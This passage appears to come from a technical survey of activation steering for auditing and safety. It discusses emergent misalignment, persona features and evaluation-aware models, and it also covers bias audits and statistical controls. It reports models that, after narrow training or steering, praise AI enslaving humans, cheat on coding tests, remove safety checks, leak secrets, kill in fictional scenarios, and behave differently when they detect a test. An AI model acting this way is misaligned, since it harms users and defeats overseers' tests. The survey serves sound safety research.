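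A decision can change under steering without any demographic bias, and a large enough edit might change any decision. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) built an "expertise" vector from résumés that were relevant or irrelevant to a job. Steering with this vector noticeably changed hiring rates in all the models tested, but a hiring model should respond to expertise, so this change is not a sign of demographic bias. If a race vector happens to overlap with one for expertise or creditworthiness, a large multiple of it will change decisions too, even when the overlap is too small to matter at ordinary strength.

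Internal measurements can also change without a corresponding change in the outputs. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reduced the gender component in the hidden states of models that make recommendations. The models became less sensitive to gender internally, but the differences between their recommendations for women and men didn't shrink to match. An auditor who looked only at the internal measure would have overestimated the improvement.

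The disagreement is about whether any realistic input could move the hidden state as far as the edit did. The experiment with names suggests that one could for gender and credit ratings. Nobody has shown an ordinary mortgage application that moves it by 5 to 40 times the average racial difference, so the sceptic's argument is strong against the mortgage study but weaker against the credit audit.

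Activation patching between real applicants would avoid having to choose how strong to make an added vector. Nguyen and Tan (2025) did this for college admissions in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They searched for a small set of directions where replacing one applicant's values with another's has the same effect on the decision as changing the applicant's race. According to Karvonen and Marks, removing these directions cut the bias by about half, but the directions worked poorly with differently worded prompts. An audit based on them might therefore have to be repeated for each new wording.

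Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require companies to show that adding demographic vectors at decision-critical layers doesn't systematically change outcomes. Almost any model could fail this test if the vectors were added strongly enough. A fairer rule would limit their strength to the range found among real applicants and require comparison vectors of equal length. If a model failed, the company would then have to look for ordinary applications that produce the same disparity, as Cyberey and colleagues did with names.

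## Bringing out unsafe behaviour

Training on insecure code, one of the datasets in the MDF study, can make a model behave harmfully in conversations unrelated to code. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, is a good test case for steering because researchers can compare a model's hidden states before and after the harmful behaviour appears.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comments. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. In these answers, it claimed that AIs should enslave humans, offered illegal advice and praised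 Nazi ideology. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time after the same training.

The flaws in the code weren't enough to cause this. The same code didn't have a similar effect when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Neither did secure code. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intent its answers seem to show. The misaligned models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so the training hadn't just switched off their refusals.

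The format of a question also affects how much unsafe behaviour a model shows. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to be evil. The lists often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. The trained model was most misaligned when the format of the test questions resembled that of the training data. A safety test that uses only ordinary questions could therefore miss much of the misalignment.

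### Searching for the features responsible

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They produced more misaligned models by training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder, trained on the model's state before any chat training, to break the hidden states at the middle layer into 2.1 million features. Their search had four steps:

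1. Run the original and the misaligned models on 44 test questions, and keep the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most after the harmful training.
2. Add each feature's vector to the original GPT-4o at every token, at 0.4 times the typical length of a hidden state.
3. Take the 40 features that caused the most misalignment and try each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75.
4. For each feature, use the highest strength that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten features with the largest effect.

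The strongest one is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The table compares steering with training, in percent of answers:

| Version of GPT-4o | Misaligned overall | Recommends illegal acts | Factually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
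| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original plus toxic persona | 57 | 54 | 0 |
| Original plus sarcasm and satire | 38 | 43 | 22 |
| Trained on obviously wrong health advice | 60 | 96 | 84 |
| Trained on insecure code | 20 | 14 | 12 |

The toxic persona feature produced almost as much misalignment overall as training on bad health advice did, but it didn't make the model give false information. A prediction of the training's effects based on this feature alone would have got the overall rate about right but missed the most common kinds of failure. No single feature reproduced the behaviour of any trained model.

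Subtracting the feature from the misaligned models made them behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports that the subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in the model trained on bad legal advice. It also calls steering a "blunt instrument", because answers are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly at the strengths needed to produce misalignment.

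The researchers chose the ten features by their effect on the same 44 questions they used to report the results. This inflates the figures somewhat, but it can't explain a rise from 0% to 57%. The tenth feature reached only 6%, even at the strength that worked best for it, so adding a vector of about this size doesn't usually make GPT-4o malicious.

### Why training would strengthen a persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues think GPT-4o learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice than a helpful assistant is. Training the model on bad advice can therefore reduce its prediction error by strengthening such a character, which then also affects its answers on other subjects.

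They tested part of this by adding the toxic persona feature to the original model and measuring how well the model then predicted each training set. Prediction improved on all the wrong-advice datasets and got worse on almost all the correct ones. This suggests that if adding the feature makes a dataset easier to predict, training on that dataset may strengthen the feature, which could be forecast without doing the training. When used to tell wrong advice from correct advice, the change in prediction error had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.82 on single examples and 0.91 on averages over 6,000 examples, where 1 is perfect. Random guessing would also score well above zero, because its score equals the share of wrong-advice data in the test.

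Unlike MDF, this forecast uses the answers in the dataset to measure what the model would gain from changing. But the researchers found the feature by studying models that were already misaligned, so they knew which behaviour to look for. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removes that advantage by extracting its persona directions before any misaligned model exists, and compares them with matched random directions. Directions found after the training that causes misalignment might describe its result without having helped to cause it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that a model's hidden states on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

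The main finding also holds outside OpenAI's models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment rates of up to 62% after adding single features to four open-weight models. Steering also brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates. A search of a million web documents for text linked to these features found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

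### Signals that appear before the behaviour

The toxic persona feature sometimes became more active even when the standard test found no misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the answers were incorrect, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests scored 0% for misalignment on the standard test's 44 questions, yet the feature was more active than in a model trained not to cheat. In other tests, the model trained to cheat was more deceptive and more likely to remove safety checks.

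Low activation of a feature is weaker evidence that a model is safe. After a few training steps on some human-written datasets, GPT-4o gave misaligned and somewhat incoherent answers, although the toxic persona feature was hardly active. The researchers think this behaviour has a different cause from emergent misalignment, and a monitor that tracked only that feature would miss it.

Harmful training also weakens other features. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activity fell most. The one that fell furthest is most active at the start of the assistant's replies. Adding it to the misaligned models reduced misalignment to below 1% in every model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Yet many of the features that best restored alignment did little to make the original model misaligned when subtracted from it.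 OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment from features that protect against it. An auditor who only tested which features cause harm when added to or subtracted from a safe model could overlook the protective ones. Adding a feature may also repair a model's answers through a different mechanism from the one the training damaged, so a successful repair doesn't show that losing the feature caused the harm.

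### Directions for three kinds of risk

Emergent misalignment covers many harms at once. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built separate directions for safety, privacy and fairness risks to find out why a new protection can undo an earlier one. They applied two protections in sequence 144 times across six models. In 57 cases, the second protection worked but weakened the first. They trained each combination only once, so some of these cases could be due to chance.

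All three directions are contrast vectors:

| Risk | Set A | Set B | Token-probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Log-probability of an opening that complies, minus that of an opening that refuses |
| Privacy | Original answers about invented authors | Altered answers to the same questions | Log-probability of the original answer |
| Fairness | Stereotyped sentences | Anti-stereotyped sentences | Log-probability of the stereotyped version, minus that of the other |

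Meng and colleagues normalised each vector to a length of 1 and called it u. They measured σ, the standard deviation of the hidden states' positions along u, and shifted the states by a quarter of it in each direction:

h′ = h ± 0.25 · σ · u

This dose stays well within the ordinary variation along u, unlike the large pushes in the mortgage study. The effect of a direction is then

E = score after adding − score after subtracting

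They kept the directions with a positive E. To test whether a protection relied on one of these directions, they reset each state's component along that direction to the value it had before the protection was applied, and checked whether the risk score rose. In some of the conflicts they examined, the second protection had pushed the states back along a direction the first relied on.

Scoring by token probabilities takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to write any answers, and it can detect changes too small to show up in a sample of answers. But the safety score is based only on the opening of a reply. A model can begin by agreeing and then decline or give a useless answer, and it can also cause harm without agreeing first. A large change in log-probability may also make no practical difference. If the probability of a compliant opening rises from one in a billion to one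 in a million, its log-probability rises by about 6.9, but users will still almost never see that opening.

Meng and colleagues' final measure of fairness risk counts a preference for either stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentences as bias. If a model favours anti-stereotyped sentences, a rise in the token-probability score for fairness would therefore mean less bias. E compares the two edits with each other and not with the unedited model, so it can be positive even when adding the vector reduces the risk. For example, if a score is 0 without steering, −0.1 after adding a vector and −0.5 after subtracting it, E is 0.4.

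Betley and colleagues compared token probabilities with sampled answers while training a Qwen coding model. The log-probabilities changed quickly at first for both secure and insecure training code, and the two groups began to separate only after about 40 steps. An alarm based on the early change would therefore also have gone off for the secure code.

### Telling a model that a script will grade it

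A vector that seems unrelated to harm can also make a model behave worse. In August 2026, researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B with a vector made from 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one added that a script would check the answer and the other that a person would rate it. The researchers took the layer 36 hidden states at the last token of each prompt, averaged the difference across the pairs, and added the result at that layer for every token.

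Steering the model towards the automatic grader made it more likely to kill someone in one fictional scenario and to leak company secrets in another. The model also sought more power in text adventure games and gave more false answers on TruthfulQA. Steering it towards the human grader generally had the opposite effects. On 100 real programming tasks, the model looked up the solution in the project's history 6 times when steered towards the human grader, 11 times without steering and 15 times when steered towards the automatic grader.

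But with the push towards automatic grading, the model also deceived and manipulated less in the games and was slightly less likely to blackmail someone in a third scenario. The researchers suspect that training with automatic graders gives models a separate, more ruthless persona for such settings. The vector might also lead the model to treat the task as a game with no real consequences.

Another researcher, who repeated the work with 48 tasks and new wording, pointed out that the original prompts differed in two ways. The script checked whether an answer was *correct*, while the person judged how *good* it was. He separated the two differences and steered with what was unique to each, as well as with a random vector of the same length as the original. These are the rates of harmful action, in percent:

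| Vector | Killing, −0.3 | Killing, +0.3 | Leaking, −0.3 | Leaking, +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 84 | 34 | 92 |
| Script or person only | 32 | 74 | 82 | 90 |
| Correctness or quality only | 22 | 92 | 38 | 92 |
| Random | 54 | 36 | 94 | 48 |

The replication supports the effect on killing. Reversing the original vector changed that rate by 70 points, compared with 18 for the random one. On leaking, however, the random vector changed the rate by 46 points, not far below the original's 58. The contrast between correctness and quality affected both behaviours at least as much as the contrast between a script and a person. The rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 runs each, so differences under about 20 points could be due to chance.

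The results on personality were different. The vector for a script or person alone raised a power-seeking score from 19 to 42 out of 100, while the vector for correctness or quality lowered it to 13. So the two parts of the original vector probably affect the model differently.

These edits don't measure how often Qwen would behave badly because of a real automatic grader. A more direct test would be to add the two statements about grading to the prompts of the same scenarios, without editing the hidden states.

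### From the steered rate to the original rate

The persona experiments leave a similar gap. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 57% of the time with the toxic persona added and 0% of the time without it. But the true rate without it could still be one answer in a thousand or one in a billion, and that difference matters for a model that answers billions of questions a day.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how common such rare answers are by giving 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, without any tricks to get around its safety training. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, so they used steering to find the harmful answers faster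 and then corrected for the steering.

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to a particular prompt, and q(x) the probability that the steered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The original model's risk is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful answers:

risk = Σ p(x) · h(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing, provided q(x) isn't zero:

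risk = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x)

A sum weighted by q(x) is an average over answers from the steered model. With k answers sampled from that model, the estimate is therefore

estimated risk = (1/k) · Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ)

This is *importance sampling*, an established method for estimating the probability of rare events. The weight of each answer is the ratio p(x)/q(x), which is small for answers that steering has made much more common. Researchers can calculate this ratio exactly, because both models assign a probability to every token in the answer.

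Suppose a model has only four possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Original, p | Steered, q | Weight, p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9900 | 0.50 | 1.98 |
| Harmless explanation | 0.0090 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.0008 | 0.30 | 0.00267 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The true risk is 0.0008 + 0.0002 = 0.001. In 100 answers from the steered model, one would expect A about 30 times and B about 10 times. The estimate is then

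(30 × 0.00267 + 10 × 0.002) / 100 = 0.001

The steered model gives harmful answers 40% of the time, but reweighting its answers recovers the original model's rate of 0.1%. With 100 samples, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.012 percentage points. Sampling 100 answers from the original model instead would give a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, three times the rate itself, and would usually produce no harmful answers.

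The correction converts an amplified rate into an estimate of the unsteered model's rate. The formula holds whatever the vector represents, which avoids the main difficulty in interpreting steering. Even if the vector has the wrong label or works partly by disturbing the model, the weights still account for the difference between the steered and unsteered probabilities, so a poor vector makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

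### When the weights become unreliable

The estimate can fail badly if the original model produces a kind of harm that the steered model almost never does. Suppose the model in the example has a third harmful answer, C, with a probability of 0.001 in the original and 0.00001 when steered. The true risk is now 0.002. If the researcher draws 100 samples from the steered model, C will appear in only about one experiment in a thousand. She will nearly always get an estimate close to 0.001, half the true value, with no sign that it is wrong. If C does appear, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 1, which would mean that the model is always harmful. Any single estimate is therefore likely to be wrong, even though the estimates are correct on average over many experiments.

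Long answers make the weights less stable, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the steered model does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Stronger steering makes harmful answers easier to find but increases the difference between the two models' token probabilities.

Angell and colleagues reduce this problem in two ways. They mix the steered model's probabilities with the original's at each token, so anything the original can write remains possible. They can also steer only the first part of an answer and let the original model finish it, so every later token has a ratio of 1. They choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point together, using a tenth of the requests.

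For the harmful requests, they compared estimates from 1,000 steered samples with rates from 10,000 ordinary samples on five models, and the two generally agreed. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts on two models, and its advantage over ordinary sampling was greatest when the behaviour was rare. But the comparison left out requests where the ordinary samples contained no harmful answers, so it did not check the estimates for the rarest harms. One estimate, for the model Phi-4, is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

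An automatic judge decides which answers count as harmful. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, a true risk of one in ten thousand will look about eleven times as large. Each estimate applies only to one exact prompt. For one request, Phi-4's estimated risk rose from about one in a million to 19% when another model paraphrased it.

To go beyond single prompts, Angell and colleagues estimated the risk for a sample of prompts and used the results to predict the worst case among n new ones. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a risk of at most τ, then

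P(at least one of n prompts has a risk above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of prompts are above the threshold, the probability that at least one of 100 new prompts is above it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The predictions matched the outcomes well. However, the researchers randomly divided 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests into a group for making predictions and a group for testing them, so most of the test prompts were probably paraphrases of requests that also appeared in the first group. Real users would ask about things that neither group covers.

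### Checking against a known hidden behaviour

Reweighting can't help if a model behaves well because it recognises a test. The original model's probabilities then describe how it answers the test, so a low estimate can be correct for that prompt but misleading about ordinary use. Steering the model to treat the test as ordinary use might reveal the difference. But nobody knows the right result for an ordinary model, so a researcher who finds no unsafe behaviour can't tell whether the model is safe or the method has failed.

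A model organism solves this problem, because its makers know what they trained it to do. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (ICLR 2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to add more type hints to its Python code in tests than in ordinary use. Type hints are notes on what kind of data a variable holds. They are harmless and easy to count, so the researchers could check exactly when the model switched. Adding a steering vector made the model write code as it did in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test.

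Hua and colleagues computed the vector from the model before they trained it to use type hints, so the habit could not contaminate the vector. A vector computed afterwards could have represented the type hints themselves, and subtracting it would then have removed them without changing whether the model treated the prompt as a test. Using the earlier model is also closer to a real audit, where investigators can't build a vector from examples of a behaviour they haven't discovered.

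A good result on one model organism doesn't show how often a method would raise a false alarm. To measure that, researchers also need models that went through similar training without acquiring the behaviour. With 20 models of each kind, they could count how many hidden behaviours the method found and how many it reported falsely.

Model organisms can also make detection look easier than it is. Researchers usually train one behaviour into them with many similar examples, which leaves a strong and uniform trace, as in the narrowly fine-tuned models that Minder and colleagues studied. A behaviour that arises over months of varied training may be weaker and depend on several signals, so that no single vector controls it. A model that learned to add type hints in tests also has no incentive to hide this behaviour. A model that learned to conceal a harmful goal might represent the difference between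 a test and ordinary use in a way that a vector from an earlier version of the model no longer captures.

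## Is the effect specific to this vector? Random directions and placebos

A researcher can test whether an effect is specific to one vector by adding other vectors in the same way, as controls, and comparing the results. The conclusions she can draw depend on how she makes the controls and how strongly she adds them.

### Why any vector can change behaviour

Adding a small random vector to the activations changes a behaviour score slightly, because the vector's dot product with the score's gradient is almost never exactly zero. Over many random vectors, these changes average out to roughly zero, because each vector is as likely to be drawn as its opposite.

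Larger doses also have effects that don't cancel. If a model refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests, almost any disturbance of its refusals will lower that rate, since it can rise by only 5 points. A disturbed model may also fall back on a default answer, as Gemma may have done when it denied mortgages.

The table lists the usual controls, roughly from least to most strict. Each one rules out an explanation only if the tested vector's effect is clearly larger than the control's.

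| Control | How the researcher makes it | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | Run the same prompts with α = 0 | The model behaves this way anyway |
| Random direction | Draw random numbers and scale them to the vector's length | Any push of this length has the effect |
| Random direction in the main subspace | Randomly combine the few directions along which real hidden states vary most | Any push along the main lines of variation has the effect |
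| Shuffled labels | Swap the two texts in a random half of the pairs, then average as before | Any vector from these texts and this recipe has the effect |
| Mismatched data | Build a contrast vector from texts that differ in something else | Any real contrast between texts has the effect |

In the loan example, a mismatched vector could come from applications that differ only in county. The mortgage study used a control of this kind, a placebo made from pairs of names within one racial group.

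### A random direction that did half the work

In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind MDF, trained a classifier to forecast whether an answer would turn out harmful, using only the hidden states at the answer's first token. To test whether the model responds to the same signal, they subtracted the classifier's weights for "not harmful" from its weights for "harmful", kept the most important coordinates and scaled the result to length 1. They edited the first token's hidden state along this risk direction, let the model finish its answer and had other models judge it.

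| Edit | Answers judged harmful | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.31% | |
| Against the risk direction | 70.00% | −9.31 |
| Along the risk direction | 81.48% | +2.17 |
| Random direction | 74.41% | −4.90 |

The risk direction gave a reduction of 9.31 points, but a random direction (last row) achieved 53% of that, so only 4.41 points are specific to the risk direction. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effect isn't a generic perturbation, but on these figures about half of it could be.

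The remaining half may also be due to chance. The study gives no sample size for this test, but the percentages would fit very small samples, since 79.31% is 23 out of 29 and 81.48% is 22 out of 27. If answers are independent, the test would need about 170 per condition to distinguish a fall from 79% to 70% from chance, and about 800 to distinguish 70% from 74%. The study also doesn't report how many random directions were tried.

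A second outcome, the classifier's average risk score, fell from 0.43 to 0.34 after the edit against the risk direction, but only to 0.40 after the random edit. The direction came from the classifier's weights, so moving a hidden state against it lowers the classifier's score almost by definition. Only the judged answers, therefore, are evidence about the model's behaviour.

### Other cases where noise was not neutral

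In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether chest X-rays showed pneumonia. They steered each model with contrast vectors for pneumonia and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and sensitivity (the share of patients with pneumonia the model finds). For one model, MedGemma, a vector made from statements about pneumonia raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.87.

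A vector made only from yes-style and no-style prompts, with no contrast between sick and healthy patients, also raised F1 to 0.87. MedGemma's scores for "yes" had been too low, so almost any push towards "yes" helped. Choosing a better cut-off for the score, without steering, gave an F1 of 0.89. For another model, CheXOne, Farina and colleagues compared the three vectors with 20 random ones at the same layer and strength. All three gave results within or near the range of the random vectors.

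The pneumonia vectors did best on the third model, NV-Reason, where F1 rose from 0.77 to as much as 0.87 even when the team chose a separate cut-off for each condition. But the starting score was no better than answering "yes" to every image, which also gives an F1 of 0.77 because 390 of the 624 test images showed pneumonia. The team tested random vectors only at the fixed cut-off, so this gain has no matching random control.

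Whether a random vector is a neutral control can also depend on the model and on the output the researcher is steering towards. *Steering the Language Axis* tested a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters on English prompts. A language vector made 99.4% of the generated characters Chinese, while a random vector of equal length made only 2.7% Chinese. But random vectors made some larger Qwen models drift noticeably towards English. English may be these models' default, so a switch to English is weaker evidence that a language vector has a specific effect than a switch to Chinese is.

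In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered the model OLMo-3.1-32B while it wrote stories. Their vector came from a probe that predicted whether the next event would be social, that is, whether it would change relationships between characters. At the second-highest of six strengths, adding the vector raised the average share of social events by 17.13 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.36 points. A random vector at right angles to the probe's vector lowered the share by 6.58 points.

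The downward push looks stronger than the upward push when both are compared with no steering, but weaker when both are compared with the random vector, where the gaps are 17.78 points for the downward push and 23.70 for the upward. Which baseline is better depends on whether random vectors generally reduce social events, but Jung and colleagues used only one, which they describe as a limited control.

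### Why random directions are easy to beat

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any vector chosen in advance. To see why, place one axis along the tested vector. A random vector of length 1 has d coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine similarity with the tested vector is one of these coordinates, and its typical size is therefore

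1 / √d

Qwen3-14B has hidden states of 5,120 numbers, so the cosine similarity between a random vector and the tested one has a standard deviation of about 0.014. About 95% of random vectors lie within two degrees of a right angle to the tested one.

This makes the random control a weak test of specificity. If a race vector works only because it has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a creditworthiness direction, that overlap is still about 20 times the typical overlap of a random vector. The race vector would beat practically every random vector, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the effect was specific to race. Beating random vectors shows only that the vector isn't arbitrary, though failing to beat them would undercut any claim that its effect is specific.

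### Matching the dose by the change in output

Equal length doesn't guarantee an equal dose. Later layers may respond strongly to a push in one direction and hardly at all to another. In their method, STEERCHECK, Luo and colleagues match vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated text. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q over the same tokens:

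KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) · log[p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and steering changes this to 71% and 29%, the divergence is about 0.1. Luo and colleagues chose each vector's strength so that the average divergence on neutral prompts, κ, was between 0.09 and 0.11.

Let c be the strength and v the vector. KL is zero at c = 0 and can't go below zero, so it starts out flat and then grows with the square of the strength:

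κ ≈ ½ · c² · vᵀFv

The matrix F, called the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the output distribution is to a push in each direction. Solving for c gives √(2κ / vᵀFv). Since the change in a behaviour score s is about c · (v · ∇s), it becomes

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

When κ is the same for every vector, the comparison depends only on the last fraction, which is the vector's effect on the behaviour relative to its overall effect on the output.

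Matching by KL can reverse a comparison. Suppose vectors A and B both have length 1, with these properties:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on behaviour per unit (v · ∇s) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Sensitivity of the output (vᵀFv) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Effect at equal length, c = 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Strength needed for κ = 0.1 | 4.47 | 0.447 |
| Effect at equal KL | 0.89 | 0.45 |

When vectors A and B have equal length, B looks five times as potent as A but disturbs the output 100 times as much. A has twice the effect of B when both are scaled to produce the same KL divergence.

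The match holds only for the neutral prompts and the 16-token stretch on which Luo and colleagues measured it. A vector that barely affects neutral text needs a very large strength to reach the target, which could make it disruptive elsewhere. The method does prevent one common bias that MDF's random baseline did not guard against. The search for each vector's strength never uses the behaviour score, so the tested vector can't gain from a more favourable search than its controls.

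### The STEERCHECK result

Luo and colleagues tested a contrast vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. The model chose between two answers to each of 128 questions, and the effect was the change in the gap between the two answers' scores. They drew 320 vectors from each of three control families. One of these, the subspace family, used the eight directions along which activations varied most.

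The tested vector had an average effect of 4.23.

| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above 4.23 | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Random in the main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The p-value measures how often a control does at least as well as the tested vector. With B draws, of which k reach the tested vector's effect, it is

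p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Testing three families gives three chances of a false positive, so the team used Holm's correction. It multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one. Any corrected value lower than the one before it is then raised to match. For the random family, the corrected p-value is 3 × 1/321 ≈ 0.009.

Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.01 before seeing the results. At that threshold, the vector passed against two families but narrowly failed against shuffled labels. It would have passed if two draws had been above 4.23 instead of four, or if the threshold had been 0.05.

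A second test measured the vector's effect on the questions where it did worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, so steering moved the score in the wrong direction by at least 1.5 on about one question in twenty. The vector failed this test against every family, with corrected p-values of 0.97, 0.87 and 0.79. The first p-value implies that about 310 of the 320 random vectors did at least as well on their own worst questions.

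The preregistered rule required both tests to succeed against all three families, so the overall verdict was negative. But a weak vector can pass this kind of test more easily than a strong one, because a vector that hardly changes any answer has no very bad cases. Luo and colleagues also hadn't established how often the tail test would detect a vector that really was specific. They treat the result as a failure to show specificity, not as evidence against it.

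### Why shuffled vectors resemble the original

A quarter of the vectors built from shuffled labels had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the tested vector, even though shuffling is meant to remove the concept and keep everything else. The four shuffled vectors that outperformed the tested vector all had similarities to it between 0.80 and 0.93, so they were close to copies of it.

Suppose there are 100 pairs, and the difference within each pair has length 1, with a component of 0.6 along the average direction and 0.8 along a perpendicular direction that varies from pair to pair. If the sign of each difference is flipped at random before averaging, the 0.6s mostly cancel, leaving about 0.6/√100 = 0.06, and the perpendicular parts shrink to about 0.8/√100 = 0.08. This new average has a length of about 0.1, but its cosine similarity with the original is typically around 0.6, positive or negative.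 Scaling it up to the common dose then restores its strength.

More pairs don't help, because both parts shrink at the same rate. In general, the spread of the cosines is about

A = typical component of a pair's difference along the average direction / typical length of the difference

For the tested vector, A was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58. The spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92 across 21 combinations of model, dataset and layer. A researcher can calculate the spread from stored hidden states without rerunning the model.

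Despite this similarity, the p-value is valid if the two texts in each pair would be interchangeable without the intended concept. That condition is hard to check here because the non-sycophantic answer always begins with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". Shuffling swaps the opening word together with the concept, so this control can't separate their effects. The similarity does make a failure harder to interpret, because a vector that doesn't clearly beat near-copies of itself may still be specific to the direction they all share.

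The measured effects support this reading. Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 control vectors by their cosine similarity with the tested one:

| Average cosine similarity | Average effect | Share of the tested vector's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |

The effect clearly depends on direction, because vectors pointing the opposite way lowered the score. But a vector 73 degrees away from the tested one still had almost three quarters of its effect. Many other directions would therefore work nearly as well, so beating random vectors doesn't show that the effect is specific to this one. The groups also mix three families that differ in other ways, so the table doesn't establish that similarity to the tested vector causes the effect.

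Purely random vectors also raised the score by 1.12 on average, a quarter of the tested vector's effect. Small effects in random directions should cancel out, so this part of the tested vector's effect looks like a response to disturbing the activations in any direction.

### Could any vector pass?

A negative result means little if no vector could have passed the test. Luo and colleagues checked this in two ways, first by making artificial vectors with a known cosine similarity to the gradient of the behaviour score. With 100 draws per family, vectors with a similarity of 0.20 reliably beat the 95th percentile of all three families, but vectors at 0.15 did not. The real vector's similarity was 0.154, so a vector about as similar to the gradient as the real one would usually have failed this smaller version of the test.

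They later ran positive controls, using vectors that should pass the test. One vector made models continue English text in French, and another made text less toxic. They used 512 test items and 999 draws from each family.

| Model | French | Less toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Pass | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Pass | Pass |

It is therefore possible to pass the full test, including the tail. But none of the three passes held under a slightly weaker version of the assumption behind the shuffling, which lets the odds of the two orders within a pair differ by a factor of 1.10. One order can then have a probability of 52.4% instead of 50%.

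The positive controls also used a different shuffle, with exactly eight swaps in every block of 16 pairs. In the example with components of 0.6, eight positive and eight negative components would cancel completely. Real pairs vary, so some similarity would remain, but these shuffled vectors were probably less like the original and easier to beat. The positive controls' passes therefore don't quite show that the sycophancy vector could have passed its own test, which shuffled the pairs differently.

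### Sham edits and mismatched donors

The editing procedure can itself cause false effects, for instance by changing the wrong token or rounding numbers differently. A sham edit checks for this by running the whole procedure with content that should leave the output unchanged, such as a copy of the existing state.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used sham replacements and several stricter controls in *LatentTriad*, which aims to detect malicious agent skills before the agent runs them. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an AI agent can do. In one test, the researchers copied the hidden states for a skill's operation from a donor prompt into a matched prompt with a different operation. They then measured how far the state at the end of the prompt moved towards the donor's, where 0 is no movement and 1 is the full distance along that direction.

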